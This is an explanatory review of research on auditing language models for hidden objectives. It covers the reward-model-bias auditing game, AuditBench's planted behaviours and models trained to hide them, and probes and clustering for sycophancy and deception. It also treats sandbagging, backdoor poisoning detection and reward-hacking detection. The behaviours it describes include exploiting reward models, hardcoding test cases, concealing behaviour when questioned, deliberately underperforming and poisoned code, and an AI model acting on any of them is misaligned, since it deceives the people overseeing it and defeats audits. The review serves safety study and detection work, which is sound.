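Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights (parameters) and a sample of its training data, in which one document in 10,000 discussed the biases. The fourth could only send it prompts. To succeed, a team had to attribute the model's behaviour to the supposed biases and identify more than 90% of them.

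Two of the teams used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break an activation down into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. People interpret a feature by reading the training texts that activate it most.

| Team | What led it to the documents | Hours worked | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A feature linked to reward-model bias | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Odd behaviours, then a similar feature | 11 | 31 |
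| 3, without autoencoders | Hints from the model, then keyword searches | 6 | 10 |
| 4, without weights or data | Did not find them | 14+ | 70+ |

Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and went through the features that became active. Team 3 wrote the opening words of a secret note for the model to continue, and some of the continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. Once a team had found the documents, it could easily get the full list of biases. Team 4 noticed plenty of strange behaviour but identified less than 15% of the list. Without the data, it couldn't rule out that developers had trained each quirk separately.

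The first team's speed is weaker evidence for the value of autoencoders than it seems. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning, using the same sentence and a small separate embedding model, returned one of the key documents in 20th place without using the internals of the model under investigation. Autoencoders did better when the starting point was an example of a quirk, such as a recipe with chocolate in it, because a search for similar texts then mostly returns more recipes.

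### Clustering the documents

None of the four teams is reported to have used clustering, but the published account leaves out dead ends, so one of them may have tried it. Team 2 did something related when it inspected features close to one that was active during sudden changes of subject.

After the game, Marks and colleagues clustered the training documents by their embeddings. They had a language model read ten documents from each cluster and name the cluster. With 200 clusters, none was about the biases. With 1,000 there was one, named "Research documenting systematic biases in AI reward model preferences", and with 5,000 there were two.

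The cluster sizes explain this result. With 200 clusters, the average cluster contains 0.5% of the documents, 50 times the share that are about the biases. With 1,000 clusters, the average is still ten times that share, but the documents about the biases were apparently distinctive enough to get their own cluster. An auditor would then have to read about 1,000 cluster descriptions to find the incriminating one, instead of reading about 10,000 documents for each one about the biases. The researchers judged that this wouldn't solve the game without further filtering.

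Clustering could find the objective here because some documents described it explicitly. Those documents all discuss reward models, so they have similar embeddings, but the model's responses don't discuss reward models at all.

### Fifty-two quirks, one goal

Clustering the responses instead would put an omelette recipe with chocolate in it near other recipes, and a poem with an extra verse near other poems. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary of the project for general readers, explains that the only link between the 52 behaviours is the model's knowledge that they earn high scores. Grouping by surface behaviour would therefore split one objective into dozens of quirks, even if it worked perfectly.

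The usual scores, purity and ARI, would differ greatly for such a result. Suppose an analyst collects 20 responses in each of 52 situations, ten that exploit the relevant bias and ten ordinary ones. One algorithm separates them without error into 104 clusters of ten. Measured against the label "served the hidden objective", its purity is 1 and its ARI is 0.02. A worse algorithm that grouped the responses only by situation would have a purity of 0.5 and an ARI of about 0. ARI hardly distinguishes the two, although the first found every quirk and the second found none, and neither result shows that the quirks come from one objective.

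A list of quirks doesn't show the objective behind them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known planted behaviours to train a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. They tested it on other researchers' replica of the Anthropic model, built from the openly available Llama 3.3 70B. Over 100 general questions, the replica's answers revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours with the add-on and two without it. But the replica never stated that it was trying to please reward models. This may be partly because the add-on had only learned from models with a single behaviour to report.

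Activations look more promising. Marks and colleagues examined six responses, in four languages, that each exploited a different bias. Out of a million features, at least one connected with reward-model bias ranked among the 62 most active in every response. So the responses shared something inside the model that a reader of the texts would not see.

But it may also be present in everything else the model writes. On 100 ordinary questions, one of these features was active 96% of the time at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A feature that is nearly always on can't separate exploitative responses from honest ones, unless it is much stronger in one group. It could still help separate this model from a model without the objective. The researchers don't report clustering the activations, so we don't know whether the 52 behaviours would cluster together.

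### AuditBench

A method tested on a single model with one planted objective could succeed or fail for reasons peculiar to that model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours in four training configurations.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. For *transcript distillation*, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. For *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they trained it on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which an assistant had shown the behaviour. These documents contained no demonstrations, but the model behaved as described when told that it was that assistant.

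Many of the resulting models described their behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. One method trained the models to imitate evasive answers. The other, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour. According to a blog post on the project by Sheshadri and colleagues, the document-trained models confessed about 51% of the time before this training, and the transcript-trained ones about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

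For each planted behaviour, a language model wrote 50 scenarios meant to bring it out, and a classifier scored the responses to check that the planting had worked. All 56 models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

Most of the 14 labels describe behaviour. A "Hardcode Test Cases" model, for example, writes code that gives the expected answers for particular tests and presents it as a full solution. The scenarios measure what the models do, even for "Secret Loyalty" and "Emotional Bond", which sound more like goals. The reward-model experiment used held-out behaviours to test whether a more general aim lay behind the model's behaviour, but there is no such test here.

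In each audit, an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the most effective tool in the comparison. That tool had another model write many different opening passages, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside any conversation.

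The researchers used the same 14 planted behaviours with every training method, but success depended heavily on the method. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for document-trained models that had learned to imitate evasive answers, and 22.2% for transcript-trained models that had gone through KTO. The plain-text tool did especially well on document-trained models, succeeding 86.6% of the time with imitation and 82.6% with KTO. In the hardest configuration, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

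### A clustering test that seems not to exist

These models would suit a clustering experiment well because there are four versions of each behaviour. One could run all 56 models on the same prompts, average each model's activations into a vector, and check whether models with the same behaviour cluster together. No published study appears to have done this with these models or similar ones.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) is the most similar work. It compares five models with different planted behaviours, briefly training each model on examples of all five behaviours while adjusting only 5% of the parameters. The idea is that a model should be fastest to learn the behaviour it already has, and this worked for four of the five. The exception was laziness, which all five models struggled to learn, including the one that was supposed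 to be lazy already. The method is useful for checking suspected behaviours, but unlike clustering, it needs a list of candidates at the start.

The main danger in the missing experiment is that the models might cluster by training configuration. Here is a purely hypothetical result. Suppose the algorithm returns four clean groups of 14, one for each configuration. Each group then contains exactly one model with each behaviour, so no two models share both a cluster and a behaviour. There are 4 × 91 = 364 pairs that share a cluster, 14 × 6 = 84 pairs that share a behaviour, and 1,540 pairs altogether. By chance one would expect 364 × 84/1,540 = 19.9 matching pairs, so

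$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{0-19.9}{\frac{1}{2}(364+84)-19.9}\approx-0.10$$

The same clusters would have an ARI of 1 against the configuration labels. They would be tight, stable and easy to explain, but would reveal nothing about hidden behaviour. An analyst who knew the configurations could subtract the average activation for each one before clustering, much as Jain and colleagues subtracted a neutral instruction. But this only helps with confounds that somebody has recorded.

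### Are planted behaviours too easy to read?

More generally, planted behaviours may be unrealistically easy to find. Developers of model organisms usually take a finished model and train it further on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this changes a small and interpretable part of the model's internal representations, whereas undesired behaviour that emerges from ordinary training may be more spread out. The auditing game had a similar problem, because its training data stated the objective outright.

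Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each quirk. In the most realistic one, they worked the quirk into the data for a normal stage of training instead of adding it at the end. They trained another 96 models to imitate the outputs of models with a quirk.

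A quirk that appears more often is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until different versions of the same quirk appeared about equally often. Even so, four interpretability methods revealed some versions much more easily than others. The realistic versions were often harder to detect than the standard ones, and the imitators were generally much harder still. Apart from these patterns, no ranking of training methods held across quirks, interpretability methods and base models, which is what "lottery" refers to.

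Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) offer a partial reply in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. They point out that narrow training also damages models, which can make a behaviour harder to find. Some organisms repeat themselves in ordinary conversation or can no longer explain their decisions. The researchers re-examined 19 of the lottery models using the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into likely next words. It recovered the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). They recommend comparing an organism with its base model on ability and naturalness as well as on the target behaviour, and blending its parameters back towards the base model's if it has drifted too far.

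These results conflict less than they appear to. Szablewski's team changed how the quirk entered training, while the reply is about how much of the original model survived that training. A correlation across 19 small models can't show that keeping the knowledge made the quirk readable, but it does undermine the view that planted behaviours are always too easy. If clustering failed on a model organism damaged by training, it might still work on one that kept more of its original knowledge.

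AuditBench answers the objection by varying the training method, so that no tool can look good merely because it suits one method. That seems right insofar as the methods differ in relevant ways, but all four add the behaviour to a finished model. Researchers could instead study behaviour that nobody planted, such as the changes that *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces to post-training data, but then they would have no known answer to check their results against. For the moment, a clustering result would be more convincing if it held for the same behaviour planted in several ways, including at least one like the integrated method in the lottery study.

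### When the behaviour is rare

All these experiments measure a behaviour on prompts chosen to bring it out. In ordinary use the behaviour may hardly ever appear, which makes it hard to find by clustering. Suppose a model acts on its hidden goal in one response per 1,000. With HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size set to 128, one of the values that worked best for Zhong and colleagues, an analyst would need about 128,000 responses to expect one cluster of goal-driven responses, even if those responses were all alike. If the goal produced 52 different quirks equally often, the analyst would need about 6.7 million responses to expect a cluster for each quirk.

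Detectors built to recognise a particular hidden intention also fail when few responses serve it, because false alarms then outnumber correct ones. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the responses that serve a hidden goal and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On a test set where half the responses serve the goal, about 95% of its alarms are correct. If only ten of 10,000 responses serve the goal, it catches nine of them and raises about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but someone reading the flagged responses in the second case would probably give up before finding the pattern.

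Real detectors can be much weaker than this. Shenoy and colleagues tried their add-on on two models that other researchers had trained to *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on tests. It produced claims of sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, and in 15.8% of responses from comparable models that didn't sandbag. If half of all models sandbagged, a single claim would be correct 68% of the time. If one in 100 did, it would be correct 2% of the time. An auditor can do better by collecting many responses from each model and comparing the rates, if the rate of false claims is about the same for all ordinary models.

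This remedy works when few models have a hidden goal, but it doesn't help much when a model acts on its goal only in rare circumstances, because more responses to ordinary prompts mostly show more ordinary behaviour. Changing the prompts makes more sense in that case. In Contextual Optimism, one of the AuditBench behaviours, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, since it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave it a tool that makes the target model write the user's messages as well as the assistant's. The model began writing messages from users who said they were from Anthropic, apparently because its training had featured such people. When the agent followed this up, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained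 model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, using the versions of both models trained to imitate evasive answers.

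## Three motives for agreeing with the user

Researchers can also give a model a motive without any training, by describing it in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. Jain and colleagues did this in their study of sycophancy with Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. They wrote a character for each of three motives:

- *Harmony*: a warm person who agrees in order to keep others happy.
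- *Approval*: a charming person who agrees when there is something to gain from being liked.
- *Conflict avoidance*: an anxious person who agrees because disagreeing feels risky.

The characters draw on HEXACO, a model of human personality with six broad factors. The approval character, for example, is flexible and lively but not very sincere. An earlier proposal, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025), described sycophancy as a combination of such traits.

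The characters overlap more than you would expect from their names. The harmony character prioritises "avoiding conflict above all else" and seeks "reassurance and approval", so its description includes much of the other two.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the 948 situations, each of which pressures someone to agree. In one, a manager presents misleading quarterly results as accurate and asks for a sign-off. In another, a patient's family insists on a treatment that the evidence doesn't support. The pressure takes eight forms, including flattery, appeals to authority and the threat of conflict. Gemma also received each situation with a neutral system prompt describing a thoughtful, honest person who maintains their own perspective.

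The researchers recorded the activation at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each prompt, before Gemma began its reply. So the clusters are groups of prompts, not responses, though they may predict how Gemma will respond.

### Subtracting the neutral run

Jain and colleagues argue that raw activations mostly reflect the situation, citing a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between two characters in the same situation. But they report almost the same similarity for one character in two different situations. If the situation dominated, the first figure should be clearly higher. Such similar figures suggest that all the activations share one large component, which hides other differences. For example, the vectors (100, 3) and (100, −3) have a cosine similarity of 0.998, although their second numbers are opposites.

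Subtracting the neutral activation for the same situation makes sense in either case. The researchers call the result a *deviation vector*. To see what the subtraction removes, write the activation for situation $i$ and character $k$ as

$$x_{ik}=s_i+p_k+e_{ik}$$

where $s_i$ is the contribution of the situation, $p_k$ the contribution of the system prompt, and $e_{ik}$ whatever depends on the particular combination. With 0 for the neutral prompt, the deviation is

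$$\delta_{ik}=x_{ik}-x_{i0}=(p_k-p_0)+(e_{ik}-e_{i0})$$

The situation's own contribution cancels. The difference between the two system prompts remains, and it is the same in every situation.

### What the algorithms found

The perfect k-means result at layer 18 also held on situations set aside for testing. The silhouette score was 0.365 at layer 18, but only 0.138 at layer 14 and 0.140 at layer 34.

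Spectral clustering and HDBSCAN each did poorly at one layer. HDBSCAN scored 0.714 at layer 22, which is the ARI an algorithm gets if it merges two of four equal groups and makes no other mistake. Merging two of three gives 0.571, which is what HDBSCAN scored at the same layer when the researchers left out the neutral prompts. Jain and colleagues confirm that it had merged harmony with conflict avoidance, because the two shared a single dense region. K-means had the advantage of being given the correct number of groups, but someone who used only HDBSCAN at layer 22 would have found two motives for agreeing instead of three.

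K-means also scored 1.000 on the three motives in a run labelled "before removal", which appears to mean before subtracting the neutral activations. This is further evidence that raw activations don't group mainly by situation.

The paper doesn't explain how the neutral points entered the four-group clustering. It defines deviations as differences from the neutral run and uses them for its analyses of geometry. If the researchers also clustered deviations, then each neutral activation had itself subtracted from it, so all 948 neutral points were zero and any algorithm would easily group them. But the spectral method compares the directions of vectors, and a zero vector has no direction, so the neutral points may have entered in some other form. The perfect score doesn't depend on them, because k-means also scored 1.000 on the three motives alone.

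### Three prompts are enough

We would also expect a perfect score if the system prompts had nothing to do with motives. In an invented example with two numbers per activation, each character adds nearly the same amount in every situation: about (3, 3) for harmony, (5, 1) for approval and (1, 5) for conflict avoidance.

| Situation | Neutral | Harmony | Approval | Conflict avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
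| Manager's report | (20, 60) | (23.1, 62.9) | (25.0, 61.2) | (20.8, 65.1) |
| Friend's plan | (70, 10) | (72.8, 13.0) | (75.2, 10.9) | (71.1, 14.8) |
| Doctor's praise | (40, 40) | (43.1, 43.2) | (44.9, 40.9) | (41.0, 45.1) |

With k set to three, k-means sorts the nine activations in the last three columns by situation, because the rows are far apart. Its ARI against the characters is −0.33. After subtracting the neutral column, the deviations are:

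| Situation | Harmony | Approval | Conflict avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's report | (3.1, 2.9) | (5.0, 1.2) | (0.8, 5.1) |
| Friend's plan | (2.8, 3.0) | (5.2, 0.9) | (1.1, 4.8) |
| Doctor's praise | (3.1, 3.2) | (4.9, 0.9) | (1.0, 5.1) |

K-means now sorts them by character, with an ARI of 1. The calculation uses no information about motives, so the result would be the same if the three prompts had instead told the model to write in French, mention the weather and talk like a pirate, respectively, as long as each added a steady vector.

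The real deviations are less regular than these, since a silhouette of 0.365 means a good deal of spread within each group. But k-means can still separate the groups if their three averages are far enough apart compared with the spread.

More situations wouldn't help, because the motive and the wording of the prompt coincide in all of them. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this *perfect aliasing*, where two labels agree on every example, so the examples can't show which one a method has picked up. He studied it with *probes*, simple classifiers trained on labelled activations to read off some property. In one experiment, a Gemma model had learned through rewards to reveal a secret number, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe to recognise the true number using only conversations with allies, where the true number is also the expected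 answer. He then tested it on conversations with rivals. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.006. Random guessing would score 0.5, so the probe had the numbers almost exactly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, although it also had about twice as many training examples.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found evidence that system prompts mislead methods of this kind. He trained probes on Gemma 3 models that were instructed to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. In 29% to 41% of the cases where the model was told to answer falsely, it gave the correct answer anyway. The probe distinguished these correct answers from honest ones as well as it distinguished false answers from honest ones, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 on the 4-billion-parameter model.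 It had apparently learned to recognise the instruction to deceive. Kumar notes that it might instead have detected an intention to deceive, and his data can't distinguish the two.

Jain and colleagues used one fixed wording per motive in every experiment. A fairer test of the three motives would use several differently worded prompts for each. If the deviations grouped by motive rather than by wording, the evidence that they reflect motives would be much stronger.

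### Replies and activations

The study mainly contrasts activations, which separate the motives perfectly, with replies, which don't. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini each reply without its prompt and asked which of five characters had produced it. The fifth was an extra character who always corrects mistakes. GPT-4o-mini was right 57.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 57.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

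| Character | GPT-4o-mini correct | Claude Sonnet 4.6 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 48.6% | 32.7% |
| Approval | 72.0% | 80.4% |
| Conflict avoidance | 18.7% | 39.3% |
| Neutral | 57.3% | 43.1% |
| Always corrects | 92.2% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o-mini mistook conflict avoidance for harmony 51% of the time. The three agreeable characters do give similar replies. For example, when a respected doctor praises a patient who has private doubts about her treatment, all three thank him and don't mention the doubts. The approval character flatters more than the others, which is probably why both judges recognise it more easily.

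The gap is less mysterious than this comparison makes it look. Gemma's activations came from a prompt that included the character description, while the judges were given only the reply, so it is unsurprising that the description was easier to recover from the activations. The judges also had no labelled examples. A classifier trained on the replies might have done better, and would have been more comparable to the probes that Jain and colleagues trained on the activations.

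They also suggest, based on the neutral prompts, that Gemma's ordinary training has left it conflict-avoidant internally but ingratiating in its replies. At layer 18, 84.7% of the neutral activations' nearest neighbours among the three motives belonged to conflict avoidance, whereas the neutral replies most often resembled approval (54.2%). However, the neutral prompt asks for honesty and firmness, so it doesn't show how Gemma behaves without a character. The nearest motive also may not be very close, since k-means separated neutral from conflict avoidance without error.

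### Motives without characters

Jain and colleagues anticipated the objection about system prompts and wrote 80 new scenarios with no character description, 20 for each motive and 20 neutral ones. In the scenarios with a motive, the situation supplied it: a vulnerable person wants reassurance (harmony), there is a chance of recognition or promotion (approval), or someone is hostile and may retaliate (conflict avoidance). A probe trained on some of the activations from these scenarios and tested on the rest identified the motive in 96.7% of cases at layer 18 and in every case at layer 22.

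This rules out the character descriptions as the explanation, but it reintroduces a confound that the original design had removed, because the situations now differ between motives. The probe could succeed by recognising an angry person, an offer of promotion or someone in distress, without detecting any motive for agreeing. The researchers also don't report whether Gemma agreed in these scenarios. It may not have, because agreement depends heavily on how a prompt is framed. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports sycophantic agreement in 93% of cases under casual framing, 5% under neutral framing and 2% when the prompt addressed the model as an expert.

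The transfer test is more persuasive. The researchers trained a probe on the original activations, with characters, and applied it to the new scenarios without them. At first it did little better than guessing (33.3%), with an accuracy of 35.0% at layer 18 and 45.0% at layer 22. They explain that having any character shifts every activation by roughly the same vector, which puts the new activations on the wrong side of the probe's boundaries. To remove this offset, they rescaled each set of activations to have a mean of zero and the same spread. Accuracy then rose to 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% (49 of 60 scenarios) at layer 22.

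So something the probe learned from the character descriptions carries over to new situations. But 81.7% was the best result from six layers, and four of the other five scored between 58% and 65%. With the neutral scenarios included, the best result was 50.0%, where chance is 25%. The descriptions and scenarios also share subject matter, so a probe that had only learned to recognise the subject of social reward or of threat would transfer too. The approval character's description mentions recognition, belonging and opportunity, and the approval scenarios offer recognition, belonging and promotion. The conflict-avoidant character fears backlash and confrontation, and the matching scenarios threaten retaliation and confrontation.

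All these results come from trained probes. A probe learns from labels and can find a difference that accounts for little of the variation in the activations, whereas k-means mostly groups them by whatever varies most. The researchers don't report clustering the activations from the new scenarios, so we don't know whether clustering would separate the three motives there without labels.

### Adding and removing the directions

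Jain and colleagues also tested whether the deviations influence Gemma's behaviour. In the injection test, they ran a neutral prompt and added the average deviation for one motive, reduced to its eight main directions, at layer 18. They measured how much of the character's effect on behaviour this reproduced, where 1 is the full effect.

| Motive | Average recovered | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
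| Harmony | 0.86 | 2.30 |
| Approval | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| Conflict avoidance | 0.40 | 2.32 |

The injection worked reliably only for approval. For harmony, the standard deviation was 2.30, so the injection often overshot badly or pushed the wrong way in individual situations. For conflict avoidance, the average ranged from 0.12 to 1.53 depending on how many directions the researchers kept, and they call that result unreliable.

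In the ablation test, by contrast, removing a motive's directions had little effect. The researchers ran a prompt with a character, removed 32 of the directions for that character's motive and measured the change in Gemma's next-word predictions. They scaled the effect so that 0 means no more disruption than removing random directions and 1 means as much as wiping out the whole layer. The highest scores were 0.063 for harmony and 0.044 for conflict avoidance. Approval was close to 0.01, or 0.068 with a different method of choosing the directions. At layer 18, where the clusters were clearest, every score was below 0.003.

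The directions can therefore produce some of the behaviour, at least for approval, but the behaviour doesn't depend on them. The researchers take this to mean that the model stores each motive redundantly. Another explanation is that they removed the directions only at the last token, so later layers could still get information from the character description in the prompt. The injection result also has a mundane explanation, since adding the average effect of an instruction ought to work somewhat like giving the instruction. To show that these motives cause ordinary sycophancy, one would have to remove the directions while a user pressures an uninstructed Gemma, and test whether it agrees less.

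### Labels from the response

Other researchers have divided sycophancy by what the response does. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user. The study used only questions that the model answered correctly without pressure, so ignorance couldn't explain its agreement with false claims. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers (cosine similarity about 0.99) and nearly unrelated by layer 25 (about 0.07). The direction for praise was distinct from both throughout the model.

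They also *steered* the model, which means adding a direction to its activations to make a behaviour more or less common. Pushing along the false-agreement direction increased false agreement without changing true agreement. Pushing against the true-agreement direction reduced true agreement without changing false agreement. A single tendency to agree, increased in one test and decreased in the other, would have given the same pattern, because the model started with almost no false agreement and as much true agreement as possible. The separation of the directions is better evidence for two mechanisms, and Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the steering effects remained when they removed the other behaviours' directions.

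Such divisions may also differ between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) trained probes to detect either giving in on a fact or giving in on an opinion, then tested each probe on the other kind. The probes transferred well in Gemma-3-12B, with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.87, but less well in Llama-3.1-8B, with 0.61 and 0.70. If even this simple distinction varies between models, three motives found in one model may not generalize to others. Both of these studies used labels to find the directions, and both distinguish behaviours, so neither addresses motive directly.

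### Clustering the detectors

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) clustered probes rather than model responses or activations. They took a published list of 16 types of deception and wrote an honest and a deceptive system prompt for each. For each pair, they trained a probe on Gemma-2-9B to tell which prompt was in use while the model processed the same factual statement. They added seven control probes for non-deceptive behaviour, such as joking or role-play.

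They then ran all 23 probes on responses from ten deception datasets and calculated how closely each pair of probes agreed. Hierarchical clustering of these correlations gave five groups, with the 16 deception probes in the first four:

| Group | Probes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie |
| 2 | Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, dishonesty under pressure |
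| 3 | Backstabbing, hoax, pretense |
| 4 | Counterfeit |
| 5 | The seven controls |

Correlations within the first group ranged from 0.84 to 0.97. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the 16 types rely on a smaller number of "deceptive intent" directions in the model.

Their data can be laid out as a table with a row for each response and a column for each probe, and they clustered the columns. Two probes end up together if they give high scores to the same responses, so an evaluator could probably use either one on similar data. Clustering the rows would group the responses instead, and an evaluator could check whether those groups matched known kinds of lie. Groups of probes can't be checked that way. They also depend on which responses are in the table, because two probes for different kinds of deception will look alike if both react to fiction and the datasets contain plenty of it.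 Since every probe began with a type from the list, the method can't find a kind of deception that isn't on it.

The groups also don't follow the meanings of the types very closely. The deceptive prompt for "counterfeit" asks the model to make up sources or evidence, and the one for "forgery" asks it to fabricate details or evidence. The two probes landed in different groups even though these instructions are nearly the same. Their honest prompts differ more, since one asks the model to cite only sources that exist and the other asks it to admit when it can't verify a claim. Each probe learns the contrast between its two prompts, so the difference between the honest prompts may have separated the probes. In a separate analysis of 2,000 probes, the choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in how well a probe performed, compared with 2.7% for the layer. The researchers interpret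 this as a sign that probes detect intent, but it would also fit probes that mainly detect the wording of their prompts.

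## Honest solutions and reward hacking in reasoning traces

The studies of sycophancy and deception labelled each item by the instruction in its prompt. Researchers studying reward hacking can get better evidence of what caused an answer, because they can change the prompt and check whether the answer stays the same. Their clustering methods come from work on image classifiers, which can also give the same output for two different reasons.

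### Poisoned training data

An attacker could poison a road-sign classifier by adding pictures of stop signs with a sticker on them to its training data, labelled as speed limits. The trained classifier would label ordinary signs correctly but classify any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that such a network classifies a real speed-limit sign by its own features and a poisoned one by the features of a stop sign plus the sticker, and that this difference should be visible in the activations.

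They took all the training items to which the network gave the same label, recorded the activations in its last hidden layer, compressed each item's activations to ten numbers and ran k-means with k = 2. On images of handwritten digits, with 10% of the data poisoned, the two clusters separated poisoned from clean items with an F1 score of 99.96%. Clustering the raw images gave an F1 score of 15.8%.

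K-means also splits clean data in two, so someone has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned. One clue was cluster size, since most poisoned classes split about 85 to 15, in line with the share of poisoned data, while clean ones split no more unevenly than 70 to 30. The silhouette score was a weaker clue because the ranges for poisoned classes (0.09 to 0.33) and clean ones (0.07 to 0.11) overlapped. Chen and colleagues got the best results by retraining the network without the suspect cluster. The new network had never learned the false label, so it mostly assigned poisoned items to their true class.

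Later work found cases where clustering works poorly. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), the silhouette scores of clean and backdoored sets overlapped too much to tell the two apart. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the groups don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports a test on small photographs in which 10% of the data was poisoned and clustering caught none of it.

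The failure of activation clustering most relevant to hidden goals involves no trigger. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) replaced secure code in the training data with code that did the same job but had a security flaw, and left the task descriptions unchanged. Activation clustering couldn't isolate the poisoned examples.

*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) clusters training examples hierarchically by their gradients rather than their activations, and discards the smaller cluster as poison. This rule discards the clean data if most of the data is poisoned. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) poisoned more than half of the data, and the F1 scores of this method and another clustering defence fell to 50% or less. Their own method, which scores each example separately,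 averaged 98.8%.

### How Gradient Fingerprint works

Gradient Fingerprint, the method of Wang and colleagues introduced at the start, applies the same idea to a language model's written solutions. It measures the cosine similarity between each layer's activations and those of the previous layer, averaged over all the responses, and uses the five layers with the lowest similarity. On logic problems, using these layers instead of all of them raised F1 by 4 to 10 points at every checkpoint and made the method 3.6 times faster.

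The add-on components at these layers are *adapters*, small matrices that modify the layer's existing ones. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the loss measures how unlikely the model finds the response:

$$\mathcal{L}(y\mid x)=-\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the response's $t$-th token. To compress the gradient $g$ of this loss with respect to the adapters' parameters, the method multiplies it by a fixed random matrix $M$, which roughly preserves distances, and scales the result to length 1:

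$$F(x,y)=\frac{Mg}{\lVert Mg\rVert}$$

The fingerprint is scaled to remove the size of the gradient, so two responses with the same fingerprint push the model in the same direction, though perhaps by different amounts.

K-means divides the fingerprints into two clusters, and the judge's reading of the central responses determines which one is the honest cluster. If $d^+$ is a fingerprint's squared distance from the honest centre and $d^-$ its squared distance from the hacking centre, the score is

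$$S=\frac{e^{-d^-}}{e^{-d^+}+e^{-d^-}}$$

For example, a response with $d^-=0.4$ and $d^+=0.9$ scores 0.670/(0.407 + 0.670) = 0.62. The response is nearer the hacking centre, so a high score indicates hacking. The paper's introduction instead describes a score that is higher for honest responses. This is probably a mistake, because the explanation directly after the formula agrees with the formula.

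A cut-off of 0.5 would reproduce the k-means clusters. The score is also not the probability of a hack. Every fingerprint has length 1, so no squared distance can exceed 4, and the score stays between 0.018 and 0.982 even in the clearest cases.

### What the labels record

Wang and colleagues took their labels for mathematics and programming from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a rival detector called TRACE. (Xinpeng Wang is an author of both papers.) One example in the 2025 paper asks how many irregular triangles one can form from the corners of a cube. The problem is numbered 24, which is also the answer. A model trained on such hints first reaches a wrong number, then seems to notice its mistake and answers 24. Without the hint, it answers 48 and doesn't correct itself.

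The counterfactual test repeats the problem with a wrong hint. It gives good evidence that an answer depended on the hint, which a reader of the reasoning could easily miss. However, the test compares two separately generated answers, so chance can affect the label. A model that honestly solves a problem seven times in ten will sometimes fail the second time and appear to be reward hacking. A model will also appear to be reward hacking if it could have solved the problem but the wrong hint misled it.

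The logic problems have no planted hint to swap, so GPT-5 labels the responses. It checks the reasoning against a list of requirements, such as applying each rule correctly and covering every necessary case. A response that picks the right option but contains a serious error counts as a hack, so an honest attempt with such an error can get the same label as a guess. The label mainly measures whether the reasoning is sound, and is less informative about where the answer came from.

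### Results on three tasks

Wang and colleagues compared their method with TRACE and with a *monitor*, a language model that reads each response and decides whether it is cheating. These are the approximate F1 scores, with the mathematics figures taken from the early checkpoints:

| Task | Gradient Fingerprint | TRACE | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.67–0.77 | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |
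| Programming | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
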